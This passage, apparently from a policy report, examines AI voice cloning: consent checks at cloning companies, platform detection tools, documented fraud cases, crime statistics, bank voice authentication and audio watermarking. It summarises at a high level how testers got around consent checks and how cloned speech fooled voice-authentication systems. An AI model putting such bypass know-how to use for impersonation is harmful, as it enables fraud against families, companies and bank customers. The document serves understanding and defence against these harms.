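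Some companies also monitor what customers generate. ElevenLabs says its systems can block certain content in advance, including scams, and can trace a clip to the account that made it. It also employs human reviewers. Reviewers can recognise a scam script, such as one asking a grandmother for bail money, but they cannot tell from a chapter of a novel whether the narrator consented.

### OpenAI's delay of Voice Engine

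For a time, OpenAI chose not to offer voice cloning to the public. It developed a model called Voice Engine in late 2022 and used it in September 2023 to give ChatGPT a voice based on real speakers it had selected. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* explains that the company limited the launch to that purpose because of the new risks. In March 2024, OpenAI revealed that Voice Engine could imitate a person from a 15-second sample, but it gave only a few partners access. FlowingData (2024) quotes OpenAI's promise to decide later "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale".

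OpenAI required partners using its voice-cloning tool to obtain explicit consent from each speaker. It also said any wide release should include a way to verify that speakers were knowingly taking part, and a list of blocked voices. A year later, it had still not released the tool. It now lets customers clone a voice if the speaker records a sentence giving consent.

By delaying, OpenAI avoided launching public voice cloning before it had a consent check. The delay did much less to keep cloning away from fraudsters, because ElevenLabs and others were already selling it.

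### Consumer Reports' test of six products

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined how much protection these checks offered in practice. Brookman described the method to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025). Researchers chose six free or cheap products whose makers took different approaches to misuse, and tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. The table combines Brookman's account with a report by NBC Miami.

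| Product | Consent check in early 2025 | Could researchers clone the voice? | Name or email enough for an account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar | Yes, easily | No |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar | Yes, easily | Yes |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar | Yes, easily | Yes |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar | Yes, easily | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | Yes, after getting around the check | No |
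| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Not easily | Yes |

Brookman groups Resemble AI with Descript as a company that made misuse harder, but NBC Miami reports that the researchers easily got around Resemble AI's check. NBC Miami considers only Descript's safeguard "somewhat effective". However, Descript asked customers only for a name or email address, so it would have known little about anyone who got around its safeguard. ElevenLabs knew more about its customers but didn't require anything from the speaker.

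Consumer Reports deliberately picked companies with different practices, so four failures out of six do not mean that two-thirds of the market had no proper check. The researchers also used only one person's voice, but this matters less because one success is enough to show that a product will clone a voice without the speaker's consent. In 2024, the investigative outlet Proof reached a similar conclusion about most of eight platforms, according to letters from Senator Maggie Hassan published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026).

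Consumer Reports recommended that companies collect customers' card details and have the speaker record a unique script. It also suggested that staff might supervise cloning instead of leaving customers to do it alone. Its report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* argues that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection law. More than 75,000 people signed a petition for tougher enforcement, which the organisation later gave to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to its *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*.

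### A second look at Speechify

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole test, but the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tested Speechify with law students from UCLA. By then Speechify had added a step in which the user reads a script aloud. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) says the testers used free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of a private person and of a public figure who had not licensed his voice. They also tried scripts from known scams, and Speechify generated audio for all of them.

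The complaint alleges that the script step is deceptive because people will assume it works, though it offers no real protection. If regulators accept that argument, a useless check could get a company into more trouble than having no check. The group also relies on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which looks harder to apply because copying one particular person is not the main purpose of Speechify's software.

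These are allegations about one product, from a group that asked the FTC and state attorneys general on 27 July to investigate (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). Still, Speechify's new script step shows why a list of companies' safeguards is weak evidence unless someone tests whether they work.

### YouTube's search for faces and voices

A company that hosts audio usually doesn't know whose voice is in a clip, or whether that person agreed. YouTube has tried to solve this with likeness detection. To enrol, a person submits a government identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube says verification can take up to five days. The software then searches uploads for AI-generated or altered videos that show that face. The person reviews each match and decides whether to request removal.

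In 2025, YouTube extended its likeness detection tool to everyone in its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with creators, according to Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). It later began a pilot for officials, journalists and political candidates, described in YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*. In 2026, YouTube opened the tool to all adult creators, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*.

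YouTube's likeness detection tool still doesn't seem to cover speech in a cloned voice when no face is on screen. YouTube added voice matching in September 2026, but *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes it as an extra layer to make matches more accurate. Two months later, *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) still defined the system as face-matching technology.

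YouTube now detects AI-simulated singing voices, as Diab (2026) announced on 4 December in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*. The company is also restricting payouts for AI-generated music, according to Flynn (2026) in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*. A singer may therefore learn about a clone automatically, while a narrator like Nora has to find it herself.

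### One complaint from discovery to decision

Suppose the diet-pill advertisement appears on YouTube with Nora's cloned voice over pictures of a kitchen, and a listener who recognises her sends her the link. Even if Nora has enrolled in likeness detection, the software would miss the advertisement because it looks for her face, which the video doesn't show.

Absolute Label Services' *Protecting Your Face and Identity on YouTube* directs people to YouTube's privacy complaint process if someone has cloned only their voice. The person complaining identifies the video and explains how it uses their voice. Under YouTube's usual privacy procedure, the uploader has 48 hours to edit or remove the video before YouTube reviews the complaint, which is enough time for a scammer to deceive many people.

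The reviewer then decides whether the voice is realistic and identifiable as Nora's. A president's voice is easy to identify because the reviewer already knows it, but a narrator's is hard, so Nora should include a link to a genuine recording of hers. The reviewer also considers whether the video is parody or satire, which a plain sales pitch is not. If YouTube agrees with Nora, it takes the video down.

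If the advertisement had also shown Nora's face, likeness detection could have found it, and she could then have made a claim that blocks the video. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that the uploader can dispute such a claim on four grounds and receives no strike, a penalty that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel. This is fair to a comedian who made an honest mistake, but it gives a repeat offender little reason to stop.

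Either way, the clone still exists, so Nora may do better by also complaining to the company whose software made it. ElevenLabs offers a free tool that checks whether a clip came from its service. If this one did, she can ask the company to trace the account and delete the clone. Otherwise, she has to keep reporting videos one at a time.

### Spotify, TikTok and Meta

Since September 2025, Spotify has allowed vocal impersonation in music only when the artist has authorised it. This rule is stricter than American copyright law, but Spotify wrote it for music, so Nora might first have to persuade the company that it covers an audiobook.

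TikTok forbids realistic AI-generated content that uses a private adult's likeness without permission, and its AI rules cover audio as well as video. It gives public figures less protection but still forbids fake endorsements. This reverses the pattern in *Midler* and the Indian cases, where fame made a voice worth protecting. Nora would probably count as a private person and benefit from the stricter rule.

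Meta relies more on labels. People who post realistic AI-generated speech on Facebook or Instagram must disclose it, but the disclosure rule doesn't require the speaker's consent. To get the advertisement removed, Nora would have to show that it broke another rule, such as those against scams or impersonation. Meta also uses facial recognition to catch fake celebrity advertisements, but this doesn't help when an advertisement copies only a person's voice.

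The effect of all three policies depends on how staff apply them to a particular clip. A host can also change its policy at any time, whereas a right under state law lasts until the legislature repeals it.

### Missing figures

Nobody outside these companies can say how well their rules work. In April 2026 Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED, asking how many users they had banned for fraud, how many attempts at non-consensual cloning they had detected, and how many of those attempts they had caught before the software produced a clone. Her letter to ElevenLabs also asked for the success rate of its No Go Voices list.

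When a reporter asked, ElevenLabs gave a general description of its safeguards, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). The other three companies did not immediately respond. Lovo filed for bankruptcy six weeks later. No formal replies to the senator's letters appear to be public.

Even full answers from companies could mislead. A company that blocked 900 unauthorized cloning attempts and later found 100 clones that got through could advertise a 90% success rate, but that rate would leave out every clone it never noticed. Outside testers could produce a better estimate by trying to clone a known number of voices, with the speakers' permission, and counting how many attempts succeed. Consumer Reports did this on a very small scale.

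Spotify said in 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year, but that figure doesn't show how many contained a cloned voice. None of the four hosts appears to publish how many people complain about voice clones, how often it agrees with them, or how often it removes a lawful clip by mistake. Without the last figure, there is no way to tell whether the free-speech critics of the NO FAKES Act are right about how platforms behave.

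### Privacy and people who cannot speak

Stricter checks would require people to hand over more personal information. Someone who wants YouTube to look for fakes must first give it an identity document and a video of their face. Gulf News' *YouTube launches 'likeness-detection' to help creators fight AI impersonation* cites a report that YouTube keeps the resulting templates for up to three years. That may be reasonable for a well-known presenter, but Nora would be giving up the same data for a tool that cannot find the clones she is most worried about.

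The British campaign Save Our Voices Now wants the law to make AI developers prove that a speaker consented, rather than make the speaker prove otherwise. A ticked consent box would then be almost worthless as proof. The rule is fair because the company is the one that can collect the evidence, but the company would have to keep consent recordings for years. Anyone who stole them would have clean samples of thousands of voices, along with the speakers' names.

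Consent checks that require speech can exclude people who have difficulty speaking. Such a check would have excluded a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. One of OpenAI's early partners used Voice Engine to recreate her voice, and her doctors used a video she had recorded for a school project as the sample.

Platforms should require people who can speak to read a fresh script aloud before their voice is cloned, rather than accept a ticked box. The reading takes most people under a minute, and it stops a stranger who has only an audiobook of the speaker. For patients who can't speak, a company could accept other evidence, such as written or eye-tracked consent confirmed by a speech therapist. Staff would have to review each of these requests, which costs more than an automatic check, and do so quickly for patients whose illness is progressing.

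## Documented fraud with cloned voices

A fraudster turned away by one cloning service can go to another or run an open-weight model at home. Someone willing to steal is also unlikely to worry about violating the right of publicity. Protection against fraud therefore depends mostly on the person who answers the phone and the bank that moves the money. It is hard to say how much fraud involves cloned voices, because victims can rarely prove what they heard.

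### How the fraud works

The scam is much older than voice cloning. A caller claims to be someone the victim trusts, such as a boss, a grandchild or a government official, and describes an emergency or a secret deal to give the victim a reason to act at once and tell nobody. The caller then asks for payment by a method that is hard to reverse, such as a transfer abroad, cryptocurrency or cash handed to a courier.

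A cloned voice mainly helps a fraudster pass as someone else. Suppose somebody calls Nora Feld's father in her voice, crying, and says she needs bail money. The voice may persuade him, but fear and a poor phone line may also do so. Callers have long committed this kind of fraud without voice-cloning software. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged 25 Canadians over a scheme in which callers posing as grandchildren in trouble allegedly took $21 million from older people. The prosecutors did not need to prove that anyone had cloned a voice.

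A victim's certainty that a voice was cloned is weak evidence that it was. The evidence is much stronger if experts have examined a recording or the person who made the clone admits it. An official finding falls in between, especially when investigators do not explain how they reached it.

### Transfers by company staff

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone he believed was his boss, the head of the company's German parent. The caller told him to pay €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within an hour, and he did. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), he recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The fraudsters rang again to say that the parent company had refunded the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. He refused because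 no refund had arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number.

The case became famous as an early theft with a cloned voice, on thin evidence. The claim that the voice was cloned came from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the company's insurer. Kirsch cloned his own voice with commercial software and thought the result sounded real, which shows that cloning was possible but not that it was used in the theft. A good human mimic would explain the facts about as well. The police investigation ended, and Kirsch said investigators had not identified a suspect.

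An official source documents a larger theft in January 2020. The branch manager of a Japanese company in Hong Kong took a call from someone who sounded like a director and said the company was about to make an acquisition. Emails that seemed to come from the director and a lawyer supported the story, and the manager transferred $35 million. Early reports wrongly described the victim as a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates. The current version of Forbes' *Fraudsters Cloned Company Director's Voice In $35 Million Bank Heist, Police Find* (2021) corrects this mistake.

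Emirati investigators concluded that the thieves had used "deep voice" technology, according to a request for American help in tracing the money, quoted in Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft*. The request describes a scheme involving at least 17 people and identifies two transfers to American accounts, according to *Deep Voice Facilitated $35 Million Bank Heist in 2020* (2021). The transfers totaled about $416,000, just over 1% of the $35 million stolen. Forbes found little further detail in the document, so outsiders cannot check how the investigators knew that the voice was artificial. The emails alone might have been enough to fool the manager.

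In early 2024, fraudsters took about HK$200 million (US$25 million) from the engineering company Arup. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam until the finance chief and several colleagues appeared to join a video meeting. The employee then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

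Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared fakes of the other participants from public recordings. Arup later confirmed that the fraud involved fake voices and images. These statements are better evidence than an insurer's opinion, although the police did not publish a forensic analysis. The case provides little evidence about voice cloning alone, because the employee was convinced by seeing several familiar people as well as hearing them.

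### Ministers and officials

In February 2025, several of Italy's richest business people received calls from someone posing as the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, or his staff. The caller wanted money to free Italian journalists held hostage in the Middle East and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. He later said it had all seemed real. Police traced the money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it.

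Many reports described the voice as an AI clone of Crosetto's, but the public evidence is mainly that victims recognised it, having heard him on television or known him personally. Victims also had difficulty checking the scammers' story with others, because a real hostage negotiation would be secret.

People impersonating American officials seem to have sought information and access to accounts as much as money. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior officials. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists another warning, issued in December because the campaign was continuing. In a July 2025 cable, the State Department described an impostor who had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails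 for at least two of them. Experts can examine recorded voicemails, but the government has not published an analysis.

### Calls to families

In the best-known family case, an Arizona mother named Jennifer DeStefano told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that she had answered a call and heard what she was sure was her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man then said he had kidnapped the girl and demanded $1 million, which he later reduced to $50,000. DeStefano paid nothing and, with help from other people, reached her daughter, who was safe.

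DeStefano had no doubt that the voice was her child's, but a few seconds of sobbing may be easy to misidentify, particularly after a stranger describes a kidnapping. Without a recording, nobody can tell whether the sound was a clone, an actor or another child. The same is true of most family cases, because victims seldom record unexpected calls and the police have little reason to investigate how the voice was made if they cannot find the caller.

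The table grades the evidence in each case, including a political robocall that involved no theft.

| Case | Evidence of a clone | Grade | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| British energy company, 2019 | Victim recognised the voice; insurer suspected software | Impression | €220,000 |
| Hong Kong branch of a Japanese company, 2020 | Emirati investigators' finding | Official | $35 million |
| Jennifer DeStefano, 2023 | She recognised her daughter's voice | Impression | None |
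| Arup, 2024 | Statements by police and the company | Official | About $25 million |
| Guido Crosetto, 2025 | Victims recognised the voice | Impression | Nearly €1 million, later frozen |
| Marco Rubio, 2025 | State Department cable | Official | None |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | Analysis of the recording; admissions by those involved | Forensic | None |

### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democratic voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It used one of Biden's favourite expressions, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told them to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. The call appeared to come from the number of a prominent local Democrat.

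Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the fake Biden robocall. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but the campaign denied any involvement. A street magician told NBC News that Kramer had hired him to make the recording, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Audio experts who analysed the recording concluded that it was synthetic and probably made with ElevenLabs' software.

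The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, or roughly $600 for each of the nearly 10,000 calls it counted. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) applies the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. That law would not have applied, however good the imitation of Biden was, if Kramer had displayed his own number.

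The FCC also proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls (Fortune, 2024). Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to change its business practices (NHPR, 2024).

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He testified that he wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI. His lawyers also argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had not approved its date. On 13 June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. Juries do not give reasons for their verdicts, so it is unclear which argument persuaded this one.

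Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a non-partisan group, had meanwhile sued Kramer in federal court. The acquittal did not block their suit, because a civil claim has a lower standard of proof and they relied on different laws. Kramer did not defend himself, so the court treated the factual allegations as true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge calculated each voter's damages as follows:

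($500 under federal telephone law + $2,000 under state election law) × 3 = $7,500

The sum was tripled to penalise Kramer for acting knowingly. All three voters had realised the call was fake and voted anyway, but the laws set fixed sums and did not require them to prove a loss. District judge Steven McAuliffe accepted the recommendation, The Center Square reports. The final judgment also permanently bars Kramer from running deceptive robocall campaigns that intimidate voters, according to the League of Women Voters.

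Kramer said after the verdict that he would not pay the $6 million fine. According to CyberScoop, the FCC had given him 30 days to pay before it would turn to the Justice Department. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's system of fines but confirmed that the agency cannot force anyone to pay. To collect a fine, the Justice Department must sue in a federal court, which considers the case from the beginning (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

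Before the robocall, the FCC had a poor record of collecting fines from illegal robocallers. The Wall Street Journal calculated in 2019 that the agency had fined them more than $208 million since 2015 and collected $6,790 (techyes, 2019). The agency had more success with Lingo, which could not easily disappear and needed to stay in business.

### What the annual figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Its annual report includes a separate count of AI-related complaints for the first time: 22,364, with reported losses of $893 million. The FBI applies this label to any complaint that mentions AI, so the total can include losses that didn't involve deepfakes.

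This could produce errors in both directions. A victim of a fake "AI trading robot" might mention AI even if the swindler used none, while a grandmother who never suspected that her grandson's voice was cloned would not. The FBI acknowledges that many victims do not realise how much AI was involved.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
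| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise covers fraudulent transfers like those above, whether the request came by email, phone or video. Investment fraud makes up about 71% of the AI total, and much of it involves chatbots and fake videos of celebrities. The closest category to family voice fraud is "distress" scams, in which a relative seems to need urgent help. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams. The FBI discusses this sum in its chapter on AI but does not make clear whether every case involved a cloned voice.

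The FBI says each complaint has exactly one crime type, but the AI complaints listed by type in the detailed tables add up to only 13,496 and about $799 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints and $94 million unexplained. The missing complaints may lack a final classification, but the gap is a reason not to rely on small differences between categories.

Consumers sent the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). More than a million of the reports concerned impostors, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* puts losses to fake businesses at nearly $1 billion and losses to fake government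 officials at about $920 million.

These categories describe whom the fraudster pretended to be, not how, so an email from a fake bank and a call in a cloned voice could fall into the same one. The FTC's figures also cannot be added to the FBI's, because a victim may complain to both agencies.

Many victims complain to neither, so some groups try to estimate the true total. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online crime in 2025, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about 7.1 times the corresponding FBI figures, so the AI estimate seems to be the FBI's number multiplied by a general allowance for unreported crime. It has all the faults of the original label and also relies on the assumption that victims of AI fraud report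 it as often as other victims do.

### Why company surveys cannot give a rate

Security companies publish much more alarming numbers. In 2023 McAfee, which sells protection against online fraud, surveyed 7,000 people in seven countries. A quarter said they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam. News reports often repeat this figure as though a quarter of people had been targeted themselves.

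Counting acquaintances greatly inflates the result. Suppose only 1% of people have received such a call, and each respondent would hear about it if it happened to any of 30 friends and relatives. If the cases are independent, the share who could truthfully answer yes is:

1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27%

A survey could therefore find "one in four" when 99 people in 100 had never received such a call. McAfee did report personal experience separately, and 10% of respondents said it had happened to them. But respondents had no better way than DeStefano to know whether the voice was a clone. Surveys like this measure how many people believe they have encountered a voice clone, which partly depends on how many news stories about voice clones they have read.

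Measuring the share of fraudulent calls that use cloned voices would require a random sample of recorded fraudulent calls and a reliable way to test the recordings for cloning. Banks and phone companies are better placed than pollsters to collect that sample, though recording private calls would create its own consent problem.

### Voices as bank passwords

Some banks let customers verify their identity by voice. The bank stores a voiceprint, usually a speaker embedding, and compares it with the caller's voice. Developers grade voice clones by the same comparison, so improving a clone also tends to make it more likely to pass the bank's check.

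Journalists have shown that a cloned voice can get past a bank's security checks. In 2023 the reporter Joseph Cox got into his own account at Lloyds Bank with an AI copy of his voice, though he also had to give his date of birth. The following year a BBC reporter, Shari Vahl, used a clone of her own voice to pass the checks at Santander and Halifax. Each demonstration involved one person with a clean recording and full knowledge of the account, so they don't show how often a clone would pass.

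In 2023, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, tested voice-authentication systems with cloned speech, altered to remove the signs that security software looks for. They fooled the weakest systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts. Against Amazon's commercial system, they succeeded in about 10% of four-second attacks, rising to more than 40% within 30 seconds. Limiting the number of attempts would help, but even a 10% chance of success is far too high for a password.

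HSBC said in 2021 that its voice checks had stopped £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in Britain in a year. That is the bank's own estimate, and it dates from before cloning was cheap and easy. A voice check may still catch an impostor who doesn't try to sound like the customer, but passing one should not be enough on its own to move money. A bank that also asks for approval in its app loses little if a clone gets past the voice check.

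### Rules that reach the caller

In February 2024, shortly after the Biden robocall, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers generally need consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice. The law already covered Kramer's message because it was a recording, so the ruling matters more for software that generates replies during a call. Without the ruling, a company might have argued that the software's voice was neither artificial nor prerecorded.

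The law requires consent from the person receiving the call, not from the person whose voice the call uses. A company could, without breaking this law, use a clone of Nora's voice to call customers who had consented, and she would have to rely on other laws to object.

In August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative organisation, asked the FCC to let political campaigns use artificial voices to call mobile phones without consent. Rouzer (2026) warned in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* that this could spread deepfakes of recognisable voices. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, also objected (Common Dreams, *'The Risk Here Is Severe'*, 2026). Club for Growth's president argued that political speech deserves the same treatment as calls about parcels and doctors' appointments (Token Runner, *Robocalls Before the Midterms*, 2026). The FCC told Reuters in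 October that it had "zero plans" to act on the request.

Since April 2024, an FTC rule has prohibited impersonating businesses and government agencies, such as by posing as a tax official. The FTC can sue violators for refunds and for penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule does not cover impersonating individuals, such as a victim's grandson, though the FTC proposed extending it to them in 2024. Fraud that impersonates a relative is still a crime.

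The FTC needs an identifiable defendant to sue, and neither agency can do much about an unidentified caller abroad. The companies the FTC pursued over impersonation in 2025 included sellers of tax help, debt relief and health insurance, which had American addresses and bank accounts. It brought 40 actions against fraudulent schemes of all kinds in the 2025 financial year, and consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in the 2025 calendar year. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because one action can help thousands of victims.

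### Freezing and refunding payments

Banks can stop or recall a payment without knowing who made the call. When a victim reports a transfer quickly, the FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. In 2025 it made this request in 3,900 cases, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake (58%). In one case, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to an account that the FBI had already flagged after an earlier theft. The receiving bank raised the alarm, and the city's bank recalled the payment.

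The 58% applies only to cases that the FBI chose for this process, probably those with the best chance of success. These cases make up about 0.4% of all complaints, and the frozen money equals about 3% of all reported losses. Freezing money also doesn't guarantee its return. The figures still show that speed matters, and speed also made Moratti's transfer recoverable.

Britain goes further by making banks refund many victims. Since October 2024, customers tricked into making a domestic bank transfer can normally recover up to £85,000, minus an excess of up to £100. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. If Nora's father lived in Britain and sent £20,000 to a caller with her voice, he would usually get at least £19,900 back. He would not have to prove that the voice was a clone, so this rule would help him far more than a right against digital replicas.

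The Payment Systems Regulator reported that banks refunded 88% of the money lost in eligible cases during the first nine months. But losses to this kind of fraud across the industry rose 12% in the first half of 2025, to £257.5 million, according to the trade body UK Finance. Refunds move the loss from victims to banks, which gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, but refunds do not seem to have reduced fraud quickly. The rule excludes transfers abroad and larger companies, so it would not have helped Arup.

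Under American law, a bank generally has to refund an electronic transfer that a thief made from a customer's account, which may include one made by fooling the bank with a cloned voice. It generally doesn't have to refund a transfer that the customer made after a thief's phone call, so customers who are fooled by a cloned voice usually bear the loss themselves.

### Call-backs and family passwords

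The simplest defence is to hang up and call the person back on a number already on file. A company can require this call and a second employee's approval before any large or unusual transfer. The rule must apply even when the chief executive says there is no time, because a fraudulent emergency sounds the same as a real one. It also needs to cover video meetings, since the Arup employee dismissed the first message as suspicious but then trusted the meeting.

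A call-back works however good the clone is, because the victim does not have to judge the voice. It works equally well against a human mimic or a forged email. In both company frauds with well-documented endings, someone discovered the fraud by checking through another channel or noticing that the number was wrong, but only after the first payment.

Asking a question that only the real person could answer can also expose an impostor. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call in what sounded like the voice of the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive grew suspicious and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing.

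The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word. Nora and her father could choose one in a minute, but they would have to remember it years later, while he believed she was in a police cell. A fraudster could also say she was too upset to think of it. Her father can call her back without any preparation, and if she doesn't answer, he can try her husband. A secret word is most useful when the family can't reach the real person.

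No published trial appears to show how much money call-backs or secret words save. News reports also cover people who thought of a clever question more often than those who forgot to ask one. Even so, the case for call-backs is stronger than the case for any consent rule, because call-backs don't depend on the fraudster's cooperation. A bank could delay a first large payment to a new account by a few hours, which would give Nora's father time to reach her before the money left.

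## Watermarks and the duty to mark generated speech

Nora Feld's father can check a suspicious call by ringing her back, but a platform that receives thousands of clips an hour can't ring every speaker, and a stranger who sees the diet-pill advertisement online can't ring her either. Both could more easily identify cloned speech if the company that generated it had marked it for software to recognise. The mark can be a watermark, which is an inaudible signal in the sound itself, or provenance metadata, which is signed information attached to the file. The EU, California and China now require companies to mark generated audio, although compressing a clip removes some marks.

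### How AudioSeal hides and finds a mark

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe AudioSeal, a watermark developed mainly at Meta. It consists of two neural networks. The generator listens to a piece of speech and produces a second, much quieter sound of the same length, which the software adds to the first:

marked audio = original audio + watermark

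The watermark gets louder and quieter with the speech, because people rarely notice a faint sound that coincides with a louder one at a similar pitch. The detector scores each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to carry the mark. By default, it flags a clip if the average score is above 0.5.

The individual scores also show which part of a clip carries the mark. Suppose Nora's publisher uses her clone to fix one mispronounced name in an eleven-hour audiobook. The average score for the whole book would be close to zero, but the individual scores could still locate the name.

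The developers trained both networks together on 4,500 hours of speech, in one-second pieces. The generator marked each piece, and the training program then removed the mark from random stretches by restoring the original sound or substituting silence or other audio. The program next applied an edit, such as added noise or a change of speed, and the detector tried to identify the samples that still carried the mark. Training penalised both the detector's mistakes and any audible difference from the original. A louder mark survives more edits but is easier to hear, so the relative size of the penalties determines the balance between durability and sound quality. In a listening test, people rated marked speech 77 out of 100 on average and the originals 80.

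AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message that identifies the model version or customer account behind a clip. Identifying the source is harder than detecting the mark. With 10,000 possible versions and a range of edits to the clips, AudioSeal traced 56% of clips to the right version, and it attributed about 12% of the clips it flagged to the wrong one. A traced account is therefore a good lead for an investigator but not proof.

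### SynthID, Perth and the need for separate detectors

Google DeepMind's SynthID marks audio by converting the sound into a spectrogram, adding the watermark and converting it back into sound. Google says the mark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perth, a watermark from the voice company Resemble AI, also works on the spectrogram. Perth carries a built-in signature rather than a message chosen for each clip, so the mark alone apparently cannot identify a customer.

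There is little independent evidence on either watermark. No outside test of SynthID's audio mark appears to be public, and Sedaghati and colleagues include Perth-marked audio in their collection but do not report how well the mark survives.

They tested whether one detector could recognise many companies' marks. After training on six watermarking schemes, it ranked a marked clip above an unmarked one 88% of the time. That figure fell to about 63% in two further tests, one with three unfamiliar schemes and the other with new languages or accents. Guessing would give 50%. At its fixed setting, the detector found only 9% of marked clips in one of these two tests and 31% in the other. Nora would therefore have to try each company's own detector on the diet-pill advertisement, without knowing whose software made it.

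### Signed metadata

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. When a program exports a clip, it computes a cryptographic hash of the audio and writes a short record, which might state that an AI system generated the clip and when. It then signs the record and the hash with a private key. Anyone can recompute the hash and verify the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the audio or the record.

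This method almost never produces a false match, and the record can hold far more than 16 bits. But the record is easy to lose because it is not part of the sound. A platform may drop it when converting an upload to another format, and a new recording of the clip made from a loudspeaker will not include it. A clip without metadata may be genuine or generated. Some companies therefore use both methods, with a watermark that links to a stored copy of the record.

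### The chance of a false match

A detector that reads messages can flag a clip that nobody marked. Suppose it compares a clip with an n-bit message and reports a match if at least k bits agree. If unmarked audio produces bits that behave like fair coin tosses, the chance of a false match is:

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n bits agree. With 16 bits there are 65,536 possible messages, so the chance that all 16 agree is 1 in 65,536. Accepting 14 or more agreeing bits allows for a slightly damaged mark, but raises the chance of a match to (120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536, or about 0.2%.

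At that rate, a platform that checked a billion unmarked clips would wrongly flag about 2.1 million of them. If it required all 16 bits to match, it would wrongly flag about 15,000 but miss more damaged marks. With a 32-bit message, requiring 28 bits to match, the same proportion as 14 out of 16, gives a false match about once in 104,000 clips, but 32 bits are harder to hide than 16 in the same few seconds of speech.

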